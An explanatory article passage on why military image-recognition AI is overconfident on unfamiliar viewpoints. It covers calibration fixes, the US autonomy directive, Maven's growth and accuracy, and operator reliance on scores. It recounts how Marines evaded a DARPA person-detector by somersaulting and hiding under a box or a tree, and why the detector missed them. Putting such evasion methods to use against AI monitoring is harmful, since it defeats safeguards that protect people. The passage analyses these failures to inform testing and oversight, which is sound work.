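Engineers can correct a network's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, the usual method, they divide all its scores by one number, *T*, before the softmax. With a *T* of 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "mug", "bowl" and "kettle" become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "mug" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The labels stay in the same order, so the network's answers don't change.

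Engineers choose *T* using labelled images that they kept out of training, so the value they choose suits only similar images. If Simpson's program had been 90 percent accurate on oblique views, recalibrating it on those views would have left its confidence near 0.9, and its answers on near-vertical views would have been as overconfident as before. Recalibrating on an equal mixture of both views would have brought the average confidence to about 0.58, which is too low for the oblique views and too high for the near-vertical ones. Choosing a separate *T* for near-vertical views would work better, but engineers with enough labelled images to do that could also have used some of them for training.

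Another remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person. The simplest detector flags low-confidence predictions, so it would miss the confident errors that Simpson described. Other detectors compare the list of numbers that a network produces for a new image with stored lists from the training images, and flag the new image if even the closest list is very different. This would probably catch the fallen tree, but it could easily miss the standing missile, because a few compact trucks in the training images would be enough to make that shape familiar.

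Shaya's partly filled radar library poses the same problem, because the networks had been trained on other vehicle types at the test angle. A detector that looked for the nearest training image would probably find a close match to the wrong vehicle.

Recent results offer only indirect evidence on whether software can flag an unfamiliar viewpoint. Vision-language models can detect that an object has turned, but they did badly on Tasnim and colleagues' questions about whether objects were in their usual pose. GPT-5 seldom chose "None of the above" in Feng and colleagues' test. None of the experiments on turned objects described above included a dedicated detector for unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show how many unfamiliar views one would catch.

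A third approach is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This ensemble helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues found that five vision networks tended to fail on the same pictures, and all five misclassified a stretcher as a matchstick.

If the networks are usually wrong, combining them can make the result worse. For example, if five networks choose between two labels, and each is right 25 percent of the time independently of the others, the majority is right only 10 percent of the time. All five agree on about 24 percent of the images, and when they do, they are wrong more than 99 percent of the time. With more labels available, the networks can choose different wrong labels, so disagreement becomes a more useful warning.

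The surest check in Simpson's case would have been to look at the sensor and the angle instead of the image. The people running the test knew that they had changed both. Software can usually read both from the aircraft's instruments and withhold its answer for any combination that testers have not covered, as a warehouse robot can call a person when it can't identify an item. But the program would then be of little use on many flights until someone had collected the missing test data.

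### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The second test was part of Squad X, a programme run by the US research agency DARPA. The programme's aims include making infantry squads more aware of their surroundings (DARPA, *Squad X*). Paul Scharre describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on what the DARPA official Phil Root told him.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch the robot without being detected. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reproduces the book passage, in which the system stood in the middle of a roundabout and detected none of the eight Marines.

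Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. Task & Purpose doesn't describe what the other three did.

Only the somersaults have much to do with orientation. The box and the tree hid the other Marines' bodies, so even a system that recognised people in every posture might have missed them. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, but their bodies kept turning over.

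A somersault turns the body over and also curls it into a ball, a shape unlike that of a person walking. Testers could separate the two effects by showing the system upside-down pictures of people walking and upright pictures of people crouching. Speed and distance may also have mattered, and Task & Purpose gives no detection rate for Marines who walked towards the robot that day.

Two people are also a very small sample. A system that detected 77 percent of somersaulting people would miss both of them about one time in 20. But the system had many chances to detect each Marine. If a somersault covers two metres, 300 metres takes about 150 of them, and the system apparently missed the Marines throughout. Successive views of a rolling body would have been similar, so these weren't 150 independent failures, but they suggest a persistent weakness rather than bad luck.

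Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved further since then. He expects some unusual cases to remain because an enemy will keep looking for them. The Marines in the Squad X test likewise chose postures they thought the system would not recognise, which makes the test different from a chair that has fallen over in a kitchen.

Remedies based on confidence also have limited use when a detector reports nothing, as happened with the Marines, because the operator has no score to question. Simpson's program at least produced wrong answers that someone could check. A lower threshold might have revealed the two rolling Marines, with more false alarms, but it probably would have done little to reveal the Marines under the box.

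### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US rule on autonomous weapons. It requires tests to show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Marines hiding under a cardboard box are a fair example of such adversaries. If a weapon can't complete an attack within its operator's intentions, it must break off the attack or request further instructions. The directive also incorporates the department's principle that each AI system must have well-defined uses and be tested for them. If the department expected a program to work from overhead, it would need to test the program on overhead views.

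The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person must be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't have to control it manually.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives this for an urgent need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator don't need these senior approvals but must still be tested. For those weapons, much depends on what the operator knows about a target and how heavily the operator relies on the software's score.

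The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets but doesn't fire may fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the rules should treat the software-driven chain of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system itself.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It calls for AI to be adopted faster and to be reliable and robust. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which would cover an angle missing from the training data. It also orders, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security.

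A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks to American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the 90 days were about to run out. No updated directive appears to be public.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would put the 2023 directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's bill emphasises human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

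DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how well the existing rules work, and it is unclear whether the department's testers routinely vary the viewing angle.

### Maven in 2026

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known American targeting software. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year.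 By September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

Public information about Maven's accuracy is old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The figures as reported don't separate results by viewing angle, and the software has probably changed since.

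On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in a building that had once been inside a naval compound. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. Former military officials blamed outdated information, entered into Maven by people, rather than AI. When Air Force Times reported this, the Pentagon had not given an official explanation. None of these accounts attributes the strike to software misrecognising an image, and even perfect recognition of the building would not have corrected a record of its use.

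### What an operator does with the score

If software confidently labels a missile a truck, the missile may go unnoticed, and a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to analysts won't flag it for review. If the software mistakes a truck for a missile, people in and around the truck may die. A person may be able to correct either error if they look at the evidence and not only at the confidence score.

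Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At 30 minutes each, checking a day's targets would take 171 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The pace therefore didn't rule out careful checking, but it doesn't show how much took place.

*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an experiment in which software took 10 seconds to produce attack plans that took people 16 minutes. Some of the plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, a mistake officers could recognise from experience. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues for narrow uses of AI in which operators have a good idea of what the results should look like. An analyst who has seldom seen a particular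 missile from above has less experience to draw on when checking whether software has identified it correctly.

A misleading confidence score can lead an operator to accept many more false reports. Suppose Simpson's program reports 100 missiles, 25 of them real, and the operator accepts all the real ones. If the operator rejects nine in ten of the false reports, he or she will accept 32 or 33 reports in total, about 23 percent of them wrong. If a displayed confidence of 90 percent persuades the operator to reject only one in ten of the false reports, the total rises to 92 or 93, about 73 percent of them wrong.
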